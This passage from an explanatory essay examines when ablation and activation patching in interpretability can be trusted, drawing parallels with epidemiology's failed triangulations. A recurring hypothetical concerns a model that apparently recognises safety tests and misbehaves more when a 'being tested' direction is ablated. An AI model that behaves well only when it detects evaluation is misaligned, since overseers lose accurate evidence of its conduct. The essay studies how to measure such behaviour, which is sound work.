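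The fault was in how the researchers had picked out the deficient people. They could not group people by vitamin D level, because it depends on both genes and health. Someone with favourable genes who is still deficient probably has a health problem, so genes and health would become related within the deficient group. To avoid this, the researchers subtracted the average genetic effect from each person's level and grouped people by what remained.

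Burgess (2023), in *Violation of the constant genetic effect assumption can result in biased estimates*, shows why this fails. Write a person's vitamin D level as

x = αg + u + ε,

where g is a genetic score, α is its effect on that person, u stands for health and habits, and ε is everything else. Subtracting the average effect, ᾱg, leaves

u + ε + (α − ᾱ)g.

If α is the same for everyone, the last term is zero and the remainder does not depend on genes. But the estimated effect was about five times as large in the tenth of people with the highest vitamin D as in the tenth with the lowest. So the remainder still depended on genes, and grouping people by it could link genes to health.

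Burgess found evidence that this had happened. The genetic score was unrelated to blood sugar or lung function in the whole population, but it was associated with both within the groups with low vitamin D. Researchers had chosen the genetic method because it avoids confounding by health, but within these groups it was open to the same confounding as the observational studies it was supposed to check.

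When Burgess used a grouping method that does not require a constant genetic effect, the odds ratio for the lowest group rose from 0.71 to 0.97 (interval 0.75 to 1.25). The journal retracted the 2021 paper and published a corrected version (*Retraction and republication*, 2024). In the corrected paper, Sofianopoulou, Kaptoge and colleagues (2023) found no genetic evidence of benefit at any level of vitamin D. The *European Heart Journal* retracted the second study in February 2025.

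Simple checks could have exposed the problem earlier. Hamilton and colleagues note that in some analyses vitamin D seemed to protect people in every group but to have no effect, or a harmful one, overall. The original researchers later called this "a logical impossibility if all estimates have a causal interpretation". Hamilton and colleagues also used age and sex as negative controls, since vitamin D cannot change either. Both ways of grouping people produced apparent effects on age and sex, so the replacement method is not fully reliable either.

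The 2021 study looked like good triangulation because genetic and observational studies usually have different biases. An extra step in the analysis removed that difference, and readers could not have known this from a description of the two designs. The trials and the whole-population genetic results had been right, but the subgroup result gave researchers a reason to discount them.

### What separated smoking from the failures

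Davey Smith (2011), in *Epidemiology, epigenetics and the ‘Gloomy Prospect’*, lists the link between smoking and lung cancer among epidemiology's most celebrated successes. Researchers established it without randomising anyone to smoke. Any comparison between this one success and a few failures, all picked with hindsight, is tentative, but some differences are clear.

Smoking's ninefold association with lung cancer was far stronger than the associations for hormone therapy and vitamin C. Hormone therapy seemed to change the risk by a factor of two, and vitamin C by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6. By Cornfield's formula, a hidden factor that multiplies the risk of heart disease by five would explain the whole hormone result if 50% of non-users and 12.5% of users had it. No single habit is likely to differ that much between the two groups, but smoking, poverty and inactivity together might come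 close, especially if recruitment added further bias. Nobody could suggest a similar explanation for a ninefold difference. Many real causes have small effects, however, so a weak association mainly leaves a claim open to other explanations rather than counting against it.

The reasons for exposure also differed. MacMahon (2001) argues that observational studies are useful for detecting large harms from a treatment, particularly when the reasons for giving or withholding the treatment are unlikely to be related to the outcome. People take vitamins partly because they look after their health, which lowers their risk anyway, but few people take up smoking for reasons closely related to their existing risk of lung cancer. The developer's evidence is closer to the vitamin studies, because people who write safety tests choose high-stakes situations.

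Time trends had also ruled out the main rival explanation for the smoking results, an inherited constitution. Another observational study of vitamin users could not have ruled out social confounding, because confounding predicts the same association as a real benefit. The smoking studies counted deaths from lung cancer, so they didn't have to assume that a change in some marker meant a change in the disease.

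The number of studies did not distinguish the smoking case from the hormone case. Hill could cite 36 studies on smoking, and *Advances in hormone replacement therapy* counts more than 40 observational studies of hormones and heart disease. The mechanism did not distinguish them either, since doctors could explain how oestrogen might protect the heart in at least as much detail as Hill could explain how smoke might cause cancer. Smoking is also not a good predictor of which individuals will fall ill. Davey Smith gives the example of a woman who was still smoking on her hundredth birthday, after 93 years.

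## How far ablation and patching can be trusted as experiments

In most of these medical cases, a large randomised trial exposed the error. Interpretability researchers' closest equivalent is ablation or activation patching, and many of them treat the results as decisive. These experiments are better than trials in some respects. But a trial tests the treatment that doctors would prescribe, whereas researchers usually alter a model to learn how it works unaltered. The inference from the altered model to the unaltered one can fail even if they run the experiment perfectly.

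### Advantages over a trial

Unlike doctors, researchers can test the same case both with and without the intervention. Asiaee (2026) notes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that a fixed input and a fixed intervention always produce the same activations and output, so the comparison is exact. Researchers can also set any activation to any value, record all the others, and run as many prompts as their compute allows without putting anyone at risk.

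If the developer's team runs enough prompts, it can be confident that ablating its direction raised misconduct from 2% to 10%, but it can't be as sure what the ablation did to the rest of the model.

### Activations the model never produces

A model's later layers learned to process the activations that real text produces, but an intervention can create combinations that no text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a geometric example to show how easily this happens. Suppose all the natural activations of some kind lie within a circle of radius r, centred on the origin. If a researcher takes the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), the patched point is (r, r). Each coordinate is within its normal range, but the point is r√2 from the centre, about 41% further out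 than the circle's edge. Grant and colleagues also found abnormal activations in practice with three common methods, including sparse autoencoders.

An intervention can produce activations that no natural input produces. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it did in a tiny network that Grant and colleagues built. They took the average difference between the activations for two classes, A and B, and added it to the activations for the two class-B inputs. The network then classified both as A, so the intervention appeared to work. For one input, however, this happened only because a unit switched on that no natural input activates. The example is artificial, and nobody seems to know how often this happens in large language models.

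Researchers can check whether a patched activation is unusually far from natural ones. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from the average clean activation, which accounts for how clean activations vary, is more than 2. A fixed threshold can mislead, because this distance normally grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. In a layer with 768 dimensions, a typical natural activation would be about 28 units from the average. It would be better to set the threshold by measuring how far held-out natural activations lie from the average. Grant and colleagues trained interventions to stay closer to natural activations without losing accuracy, though they warn that this only reduces the risk.

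### Components that compensate

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant, because performance may drop only slightly if other components compensate. In 2022, Kevin Wang and his colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes the Mary-and-John sentences. When they removed the heads that copy the right name, "backup" heads partly compensated. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported similar compensation between whole attention layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it for individual heads across ordinary training text, but described it as imperfect and noisy. These early results left open why a model would compensate for damage that doesn't occur in normal use.

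*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) suggests that some of this compensation is not a reaction to damage. The study examined how four models judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect. The researchers moved these neurons gradually from their value on one statement towards their value on a matching statement of the opposite kind, and measured what other components contributed at each step. Of the 81 components tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, whereas an emergency backup would do nothing at first and then switch on. Straight lines fitted at three steps predicted the steps in between fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). Many components already counteracted the verdict in the intact model, and this effect weakened as the main signal did.

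Ahmad and colleagues conclude that an ablation is a dose of some size, and that the usual methods leave the size to chance. If a is the activation on a prompt, a′ is the activation on its matched partner, and v is the value the researcher substitutes, the dose is

k = (a − v) / (a − a′).

Suppose activity along the developer's direction is 6 on a test and 2 on a matched ordinary request. The difference is 4, so setting the test activity to zero removes 1.5 times the difference the team cares about, which is a dose of 1.5. If the activity on another matched request is 5, the difference is 1 and the same ablation is a dose of 6. Substituting an average value also gives different doses for different pairs. The idea of a dose is useful even if Ahmad and colleagues are wrong that it explains all self-repair, which is a broad claim to base on one main task and a check on a second.

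Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show how badly compensation can distort a ranking of components. Researchers can insert a component's activation from a corrupted prompt into a normal run (noising), or insert its normal activation into a corrupted run (denoising). The two effects are related by

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction,

where the interaction measures how far the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. On the Mary-and-John task, the head with the largest denoising effect, 2.575 logits, had an interaction of −2.281. Its noising effect was therefore only 0.294, and it fell from first place to twelfth out of 144 heads. Four backup heads fell from between 4th and 12th place to between 15th and 128th.

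Denoising can also miss relevant heads. It missed most of those that help detect a repeated name because the corrupted prompts contained no repeated name. Researchers should try both denoising and noising, especially when the two prompts differ a lot. The two methods' rankings agreed almost perfectly in GPT-2 small (ρ = 0.996) when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. The correlation was only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium with more heavily altered Mary-and-John prompts.

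Ablating more heads doesn't always have a larger effect. Ablating all 144 heads in GPT-2 small reduced its preference for the right name by 3.68 logits, while ablating only the 26 heads in the known circuit reduced it by 4.75. With the circuit ablated, the remaining heads pushed the model towards the wrong name.

### Patches that switch on a dormant pathway

Patching a single direction can also produce an effect that the direction doesn't have when the model runs normally. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains this with a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with x but doesn't affect the output, the second could affect the output but is always zero, and the third carries x to the output.

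Now suppose a researcher patches along the direction that combines the first two units equally, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the patch uses variation in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to switch on the second unit, which is normally silent. This gives the false impression that the direction carries the input.

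Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small when they looked for information about the order of the two names. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect.

| Patched in the layer-8 MLP | Reduction in preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% |
| Only the part of the direction that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% |
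| Only the part that cannot | 0% |

Makelov and colleagues found that patching one direction in an MLP apparently had a far larger effect than patching the whole MLP, which slightly helped the model. By contrast, their method also found a direction in the residual stream that kept most of its effect when they removed the part the next weights ignore, and they accept that direction as genuine.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, dispute the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They show that the test of removing the ignored part would also class the third unit in the toy network as an illusion, although everyone agrees that unit is genuine. With that part removed, the unit's direction keeps only 20% of the effect, so patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also point out that the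 46.7% effect changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. If a patch did activate a hidden pathway, they would regard that as an interesting discovery about the network.

Wu and colleagues are right that the test is unreliable. Their point about the 4.2% is weaker, because the model initially favoured the right name by about 33 to 1. Reducing the log of those odds by 46.7% leaves about 6.5 to 1, a substantial change even though the answer stays the same. Whether the result counts as an illusion depends on the claim. It is good evidence of what the direction can make the model do, but poor evidence that the model normally uses this MLP to track the order of names, given what happened when Makelov and colleagues patched all of it.

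*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) has since turned that comparison into a general check. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that if an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the GPT-2 example, the rest of the MLP would have to contribute about −55%. Distributed alignment search tends to find such parts because its usual training objective rewards larger effects. Training it to match the effect the network itself produces removed most of the excess. Tanyel and Ayvaz don't claim to settle the argument about illusions, but anyone who reports the effect of patching a learned direction should also report the effect of patching the whole activation.

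This concern applies less to the developer's team, because they found their direction with a probe rather than by training it to change behaviour. If they had searched for the direction that produced the most misconduct, the 10% figure would be much less informative.

### How much the conclusion depends on the analyst

An intervention's result also depends on its strength and on the measure of success. Asiaee tested a pruned image classifier by swapping some of its internal values between images. The pruned network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. The choice of measure made no detectable difference for mild swaps, but for severe ones the fidelity score was 0.67 on one measure and 0.58 on another.

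Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, examined how far such choices change the conclusion. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document each system's general logic, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and tool would file compatible accounts.

The study used GPT-2 small and the Mary-and-John task. It varied seven choices: the search objective, the type of ablation, the corrupted prompts, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt template, and the random seed that selects the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan in advance. One search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations, called specifications. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about where in the model the behaviour was and how many components it involved. Under the threshold rule,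 8,279 specifications produced no circuit, so the results cover the other 7,561.

Two of these specifications, chosen at random, led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to many components in the early layers (41.1% of specifications), and the next most common attributed it to a few components in the late layers (28.5%). Two circuits shared a median of 4% of their connections. They also agreed barely better than chance on which examples they got right (κ = 0.015), so they weren't different routes to the same behaviour.

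Much of the disagreement came from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When size was held fixed, the statements differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of the same size, so the searches did better than chance. Random circuits were more stable between 500 and 2,000 connections, but this means little because random circuits of that size touch nearly every component and almost always yield the same statement.

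Mahale proposes a "filability" criterion for deciding whether such a statement is fit to submit to a regulator. If π* is the share of specifications that give the most common statement, and α is the tolerated level of disagreement, the statement is filable when

π* ≥ 1 − α.

Agreement was 41.1%, below the 80% that even a generous tolerance of 20% requires. A cruder statement with only two possible versions reached 72.9% agreement. Standardising the metric, the most influential single choice, still left different statements in 59.4% of pairs.

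The criterion is a sensible minimum, but it measures agreement rather than truth, so a false statement could pass if the analysts shared a bias. It also weights every published setting equally, although some are probably worse than others, and one metric supplied 52% of the usable results. The most serious limitation is that Mahale studied one small model on one task. A planned replication on a second small model, Pythia-160m, had not started when the paper appeared.

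The developer's team tested one direction it had already chosen, so the 73.2% does not estimate how often its conclusion would change. But the team could do a smaller version of the same exercise by varying the layers, substituted values, prompts and definition of misconduct, and reporting how often ablation still increases misconduct.

### Statistical remedies

Sampling error accounts for some of this instability. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that a component's measured effect varies widely between inputs, and that methods for finding circuits amplify the variation. They recommend treating a circuit as an estimate and routinely reporting how stable it is. A team could measure stability by repeating its search on many random samples of prompts and counting how often each component appears in the resulting circuits.

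Asiaee deals with another problem, which is that researchers often look at results as they come in and stop when they like what they see. Certified Interventional Fidelity starts by requiring them to define the quantity they are estimating,

θ = E[Y(X, I)],

where X is an input from a stated population, I is an intervention from a stated population, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. If a team fixes the number of runs n in advance, a simple margin of error is √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), where δ is the permitted chance of error. For 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, this is ±0.043.

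That guarantee fails if the team can stop whenever it likes. Asiaee therefore divides the permitted error among all the possible stopping points, allowing the nth one only

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²).

These amounts add up to δ, so the margins hold at every stopping point simultaneously. Allowing the team to stop at any point makes the margin wider, and after 1,000 runs it is ±0.095. To show that an 8-point rise in misconduct is not due to chance, the developer's team would need about 1,150 paired runs if it fixed the number in advance and about 6,800 if it checked after every run.

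A more efficient version uses an imaginary gambler who bets against each possible value of θ. Bets against a wrong value tend to make money, so the method discards a value once betting against it has multiplied the gambler's original stake by 1/δ, which is 20 here. This works especially well when scores vary little. Asiaee needed 102 runs, compared with 1,875 for the simpler method, to certify that restoring a 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% of GPT-2 small's normal behaviour on the Mary-and-John task.

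Researchers can also sample suspected failures more often without biasing the estimate of the original θ, if they weight each result by the intervention's original probability divided by its new one. For example, if they draw 30% of interventions from places where they expect trouble and 70% from the original population, no weight can exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43. If they test many components and report the best, they need a further correction, such as dividing δ by the number of components.

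Asiaee states clearly that these methods don't establish whether the metric captures the right thing. A 3-head circuit also passed the 90% test, with an estimated recovery of 96.4%, compared with 97.2% for the 13-head circuit. The certificates don't establish which of the two circuits is the mechanism.

### When a null ablation is informative

Suppose the team had ablated its direction and misconduct had stayed at 2%. That result would be good evidence against the claim only if the experiment would probably have detected a real effect.

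The sample might be too small, since two cases of misconduct in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The ablation might also have left the information in the model, which the team could check by training a new probe on the later layers. If the new probe still separates tests from ordinary requests, the model may be using another copy of that information. Other components may also have compensated for the ablation, so the team should ablate the likely backups at the same time.

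Denoising, which restores a component in a corrupted run, is a useful second test. If two components can each produce a behaviour alone, removing one does nothing, but restoring either one brings the behaviour back. Here, the team would add the test signal to ordinary requests and see whether the model becomes more careful. If neither removing nor adding the signal changes anything, backup components are a much less convincing explanation for why removing it had no effect.

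The team also needs to check that its patching code works. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that replacing the activations at every position in a layer with those from a second prompt of the same length must reproduce the second prompt's output exactly, at least in models where each layer reads only from the one before. In such models, any other output means there is a mistake in the code. If the output matches and the model's behavior changes, whatever causes the change passes through that layer. A null result for the direction then suggests that something else in the layer carries the difference.

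The meaning of a null result also depends on the claim. A precise null result refutes the claim that the model needs this direction to behave well, whether or not the model has backups. But if the claim is that the model normally uses the direction, the null result might mean only that a backup can replace it.

### When a good correlation should outweigh a poor ablation

Suppose the team compares obvious and disguised tests with equal stakes and finds that conduct improves steadily with activity along the direction. If the probability of this result is 0.8 when the claim is true and 0.2 when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 4. The team then sets the direction to zero in one layer on 100 prompts and finds no effect. An ablation this crude could easily miss a real effect, so the probability of a null result might be 0.6 when the claim is true and 0.9 when it is false, which gives a ratio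 of 2/3. If the two results are independent given the truth, the combined ratio is about 2.7 in favour of the claim, so the correlation should outweigh the null result.

If a careful ablation would miss a real effect only 5% of the time, a null result has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.9, or 1/18. The combined ratio is then about 0.22, so the evidence now counts against the claim. These probabilities are invented, but the team could estimate its own miss rate by testing the ablation on models where it already knows whether the effect is real.

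The same reasoning applies when a poor ablation gives a positive result, as the team's original one did. Suppose activity along the direction varies naturally between 2 and 6 on prompts with equal stakes, and conduct hardly varies with it. If misconduct rises when the team sets the activity to zero, the most likely explanation is that zero is an abnormal value that disrupts something else. This holds only if the team has enough prompts to detect a real relationship and no other difference between the prompts hides it.

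To decide between the two results, the team could write pairs of prompts that match in stakes, subject and length but differ in whether they look like tests. For each prompt that looks like a test, it would move the activation along the direction a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the way to its value on the partner prompt. It would do the reverse for the ordinary prompts. For comparison, it would also make changes of the same size along control directions and patch the whole activation at the same place.

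If the team is right, misconduct should rise with the dose in the test runs and fall in the ordinary ones, while the control directions should have little effect. If patching the whole activation changes conduct but patching the direction has no effect at any dose, the correlation was misleading. If patching the whole activation has no effect either, the team should look at other layers and positions before drawing any conclusion. If the direction instead represents stakes, its activity will be nearly the same on both prompts in a pair, so there will be almost nothing to swap.

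## Interpretability cases where agreeing evidence was wrong

Interpretability researchers have already had to revise conclusions that several of their own results supported. The corrections came from smaller tests than the large trials that corrected doctors about hormones and vitamins. Most of these tests used existing methods to make a comparison that nobody had made before.

### Two accounts of the same small network

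Five books on a shelf can be rearranged in 120 ways, counting the one that leaves them in place. Doing one rearrangement after another has the same effect as some single rearrangement, and some rearrangement undoes each one. Mathematicians call a set of operations with these two properties a group.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine members of a group. In one task, the network receives two rearrangements of a set of books, x and y, and must name the single rearrangement, xy, that has the same effect as both. The task has only 14,400 possible inputs, so researchers can check all of them, which they could never do with a language model.

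Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix, in such a way that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining rearrangements:

ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy).

For each candidate answer z, the network would then compute the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), where z⁻¹ is the inverse of z. If z is the right answer, the two matrices cancel to give the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. The network would choose the candidate with the largest trace.

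Four lines of evidence appeared to support the proposed algorithm. Two patterns it predicted explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's 120 outputs. As predicted, the directions spanned by the two corresponding kinds of matrix contained nearly all the variance in the input weights and 94% of the variance in the output weights. The product ρ(xy) could be recovered from the hidden neurons' activations with almost no error. Removing the directions for the main kind of product matrix raised the network's loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 for random guessing. Removing the directions for ρ(x) and ρ(y) did no harm, as the algorithm predicts. The main results also held for seven groups and two network designs.

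A year later, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found what they took to be a different algorithm. The first rearrangement moves book 1 to one place, and the second moves whichever book is in a certain place to place 5. If those two places are the same, book 1 ends up in place 5. A neuron can detect this by adding a number for the first of these places to a number for the second, with the numbers chosen to sum to zero exactly when the places match. If the sum isn't zero, the network can rule out every answer that puts book 1 in place 5. There are 25 pairings of a book with a place, and knowing which of them hold is enough to identify the answer.

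The rearrangements that put a given book in a given place form a coset, so this is called the coset account. Stander and colleagues found that the neurons' inputs were nearly constant within cosets. In 126 of 128 networks, removing the neurons that didn't fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged.

They also argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account equally well. They proved that if a network counts the cosets that xy and z have in common, its outputs will correlate with the traces in the matrix account. The ablations fitted both accounts, because under either one the network needs the directions that the researchers removed. Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the hidden layer multiplied matrices, except in the simplest case, where the "matrix" is a single number recording whether a rearrangement is odd or even.

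### What both accounts had left out

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, concluded that the matrix and coset accounts had both correctly described individual neurons but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. The matrix account did not explain the multiplication step. The coset account did not specify exactly which values the neurons should take, and it left out a constant term in the output that turned out to be large.

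In their unified account, the matrices act on a small set of points. For five books, these are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, much as the corners of a tetrahedron are four evenly spaced points in three. Each rearrangement of the books moves the points among themselves. The network scores a candidate z by

−Σ pᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)q × ReLU(uᵀ(p − q)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of points p and q, u is a fixed vector, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If z is right, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ changes nothing, so the matrix leaves each point where it was. A point lines up perfectly only with itself, and the ReLU term for that pair is zero, so the network subtracts nothing for it. If z is wrong, the matrix moves some points onto others, and these new matches can lower the score.

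This account explains both teams' observations, because each neuron uses one kind of matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues reported, and is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues reported. It also corrects Stander and colleagues' claim that cosets explain the matrix structure. A function that is constant on cosets usually mixes several kinds of matrix, so cosets alone don't explain why each neuron uses just one.

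Wu and colleagues' unified account also explained why the first team's networks had learned one kind of matrix for this group much more often than another kind of the same size. A full circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common kind and at least 100 for the rare one.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations with compact proofs, a method that Jason Gross, one of the team, had earlier developed with others. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input. A program receives the network's weights and a proposed explanation, and works as follows:

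1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates how far the idealised network's score for the right answer exceeds its score for any wrong one.
3. It calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which the lead in step 2 is larger than the limit in step 3. The real network must get all of these right.

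The program must never return more than the true accuracy, even if the explanation is false. A poor explanation can therefore only make the guarantee too low. In the worst case, the program guarantees only that accuracy is at least 0%, which is called a vacuous bound.

For the unified account, step 2 needs only one run of the idealised network, because the score depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹ and is therefore equally good for every input. Of 100 trained networks, 45 received a guarantee of at least 95%. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, while trying every input took 2.20 seconds. With the coset account, every guarantee was vacuous. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either.

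About half the networks received a guarantee of 0% even under the unified account. The researchers inspected these networks and found that many worked differently. In some, the vector u varied from neuron to neuron, and in others some pairs of points were missing. Yet all 100 networks had the single-kind-of-matrix property and the coset property, so those two properties can't identify the algorithm a network uses.

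Although a tight guarantee from a compact proof is strong evidence for an explanation, Wu and colleagues acknowledge as the method's main limit that a vacuous guarantee is not strong evidence against one, because the researchers may have written an inefficient proof. About ten networks that seemed to fit the unified account still received guarantees below 95%, and a cleverer program might also give the coset account a tighter guarantee. Nobody knows how to write such proofs for claims like "this direction represents being tested", which have no exact mathematical statement.

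### Interventions that gave the same result when the claim was false

Besides observing their networks, Stander and colleagues altered them in ways that should help or harm a coset algorithm, and each alteration had the effect they expected. Wu and colleagues then made the same alterations to networks trained on addition modulo 53, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 52. Because 53 is prime, this group has no useful cosets, so the coset account can't be true of these networks.

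| Alteration | Accuracy, five books | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's signal | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100%, with lower loss | 99.88%, with lower loss |

Stander and colleagues considered it especially telling that replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, because the matrix account gave no reason to expect this. But ReLU(v) = v/2 + |v|/2, and in the unified account the v/2 terms cancel across neurons. Using the absolute value therefore doubles the useful signal, which lowers the loss of any network that already answers correctly.

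The interventions had some value, because a different result would have counted against the coset account. But they gave the same result in a case where that account was false, so they gave little reason to prefer it to competing explanations.

The first team's four lines of evidence shared a fault, since they all tested for the same ingredients. The matrices' structure was in the outputs, the weights and the activations, and the network needed it. None of the four tests examined how the ReLU neurons turned two matrices into a product, which is where the accounts differ. Repeating the tests on more groups couldn't fix this, as expected from the earlier calculation about shared faults. A second team exposed the problem by working out a rival algorithm in detail, and the compact proofs then showed how much both accounts had left unspecified.

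### Attention heads that failed a transfer test

The first team had identified real structure in the small networks but had not fully explained it. Quirke asked whether the same could happen with language-model attention heads that pass the usual tests for a role. The clock-time heads in Qwen2.5-7B, described earlier, passed ablation, decoding and repair tests. Restoring the leading head's activation over the prompt repaired most of the damage from ablation, while restoring it where the model generates the answer repaired only 6%. The head therefore seemed to act while the model processed the question, as one would expect of a head that selects addition or subtraction.

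But the head failed the transfer test. Patching its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the addition answer's log-probability by 1.209, less than the control's 1.338, so the effect specific to addition was −0.129. The patch also raised the scores of other answers, including some that were impossible or in the wrong format, so it probably moved general information about the prompt.

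Heads in other models failed in a different way.

| Model and task | Damage repaired by restoring the prompt activations | Effect of the transfer on the source prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 82% | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama, properties of digits | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 95% | −0.21 |
| Mistral, dates (five heads together) | 98% | −0.006 |

In the last three rows, the transfer did nothing useful, although restoring the same heads in their original prompts repaired almost all the damage. Perhaps these heads keep the prompt's information organized without representing the operation itself. Removing such a head would hurt performance on the task, restoring its activation would repair the damage, and a probe could still read the task from it. All three tests therefore share a fault, because a head with only a general supporting role can pass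 them.

Quirke ran the full transfer test in roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of three models and five kinds of task. In every representative case reported, the transfer failed to carry the computation cleanly. However, these heads are a small part of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Quirke did not test whether MLPs or larger groups of heads perform the operation instead.

A failed transfer is also weak evidence that no transferable signal exists, unless the method can detect one when it is there. Quirke tested this in Qwen by adding a known task direction to the prompt. This raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt didn't specify the task. But it had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, which is the kind of request the head transfers were supposed to override.

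The second check used a tiny model trained to add and subtract. In one of three training runs, the model stored the operation in a compact form, and the intervention changed the operation 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random control. The other two runs didn't produce a compact signal to transfer, so they couldn't test the method. Quirke therefore concludes that the four kinds of evidence can disagree, but does not claim that the models lack a transferable signal for the operation. That seems right, because the results are enough to reject "this head carries addition" as an established finding, but not to show that no part of the model carries it.

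### Features in untrained networks

Both cases so far involve networks that can do the task. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and his colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. These networks had learned nothing, but the autoencoders still found features that looked meaningful. An automated procedure that describes features and scores the descriptions rated them about as interpretable as features from trained models, and the standard measures of autoencoder quality were also broadly similar.

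A sparse autoencoder may be able to recover a feature that is active on "Tuesday" or on French words even from a random network, because the network still receives real text. Each word enters it as a distinct list of numbers, and random layers scramble these lists without necessarily destroying the differences between them. The feature tracks something in the text, but the network didn't learn it, and it serves no function there.

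Interventions can also mislead. Sutter and colleagues found that language models with random weights can perfectly match an algorithm for the Mary-and-John task when researchers swap internal values, if the map between model and algorithm is flexible enough. In the disputed patching illusion, a successful intervention may also be weak evidence of how the model normally works. A researcher could therefore have readable features, accurate descriptions and successful swaps in a network that cannot perform the task.

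In all these cases, structure in the text or flexibility in the tool can produce all the positive results without training. Researchers can check for this by repeating the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the model. The copy's score comes from the text and the tool alone, so only the amount by which the trained model exceeds it is evidence about what the model learned.

The developer's team could repeat its probe analysis on an untrained copy of the model in an afternoon. Suppose, with invented figures, that the probe separates tests from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.95 in the real model and 0.90 in the untrained copy. Most of the separation would then be available from the wording of the prompts, perhaps because the tests use words like "scenario" more often. The information would still be present in the real model, as it is in the untrained copy, but the probe would give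 little reason to think that training had taught the model to recognise tests.

If the untrained copy scored 0.55 instead, the team could rule out simple differences in wording as the main explanation. It still couldn't rule out stakes, because a trained model may well have learned to represent them and an untrained one would not have. An untrained network is also a poor control for an ablation, since it has no good behaviour to damage. The team instead needs a trained model for which the claim is false, as in the comparison with addition modulo 53. An earlier version of its own model might work, if that version behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. If ablating the corresponding direction made the earlier version misbehave too, the effect would probably have little to do with recognising tests.

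### An association that held up and an effect that did not

A baseline helps rule out explanations that researchers have already thought of. Fixing the success criteria in advance protects against researchers reinterpreting a disappointing result. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually candid example.

In one part of their study, they examined how a hint in the prompt affects a model when its written reasoning doesn't acknowledge the hint. They took such reasoning from Qwen3-32B and placed the same text after two versions of the prompt. One version presented a target answer as a hint, and the other presented the same words as unrelated text. They measured the hint's influence as the difference between the two versions in the log-probability of the target answer, averaged over its tokens.

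They compared the model's activations on the two versions at layers 52 and 54, and isolated the part of the layer 54 difference that pointed in a new direction relative to the layer 52 difference. They used the gradient to calculate how much this part should raise or lower the target's probability. They also tested its effect directly by adding it to the activations from the version without the hint.

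The results agreed on the 25 logic questions used to develop the method. Adding the internal difference raised the target's average log-probability by 0.0070 (95% interval 0.0014 to 0.0129), and larger doses had larger effects. Subtracting half of the difference lowered the log-probability. The calculated and measured effects correlated at 0.97. The only warning sign was that the advantage over a random direction of the same size was not quite distinguishable from zero.

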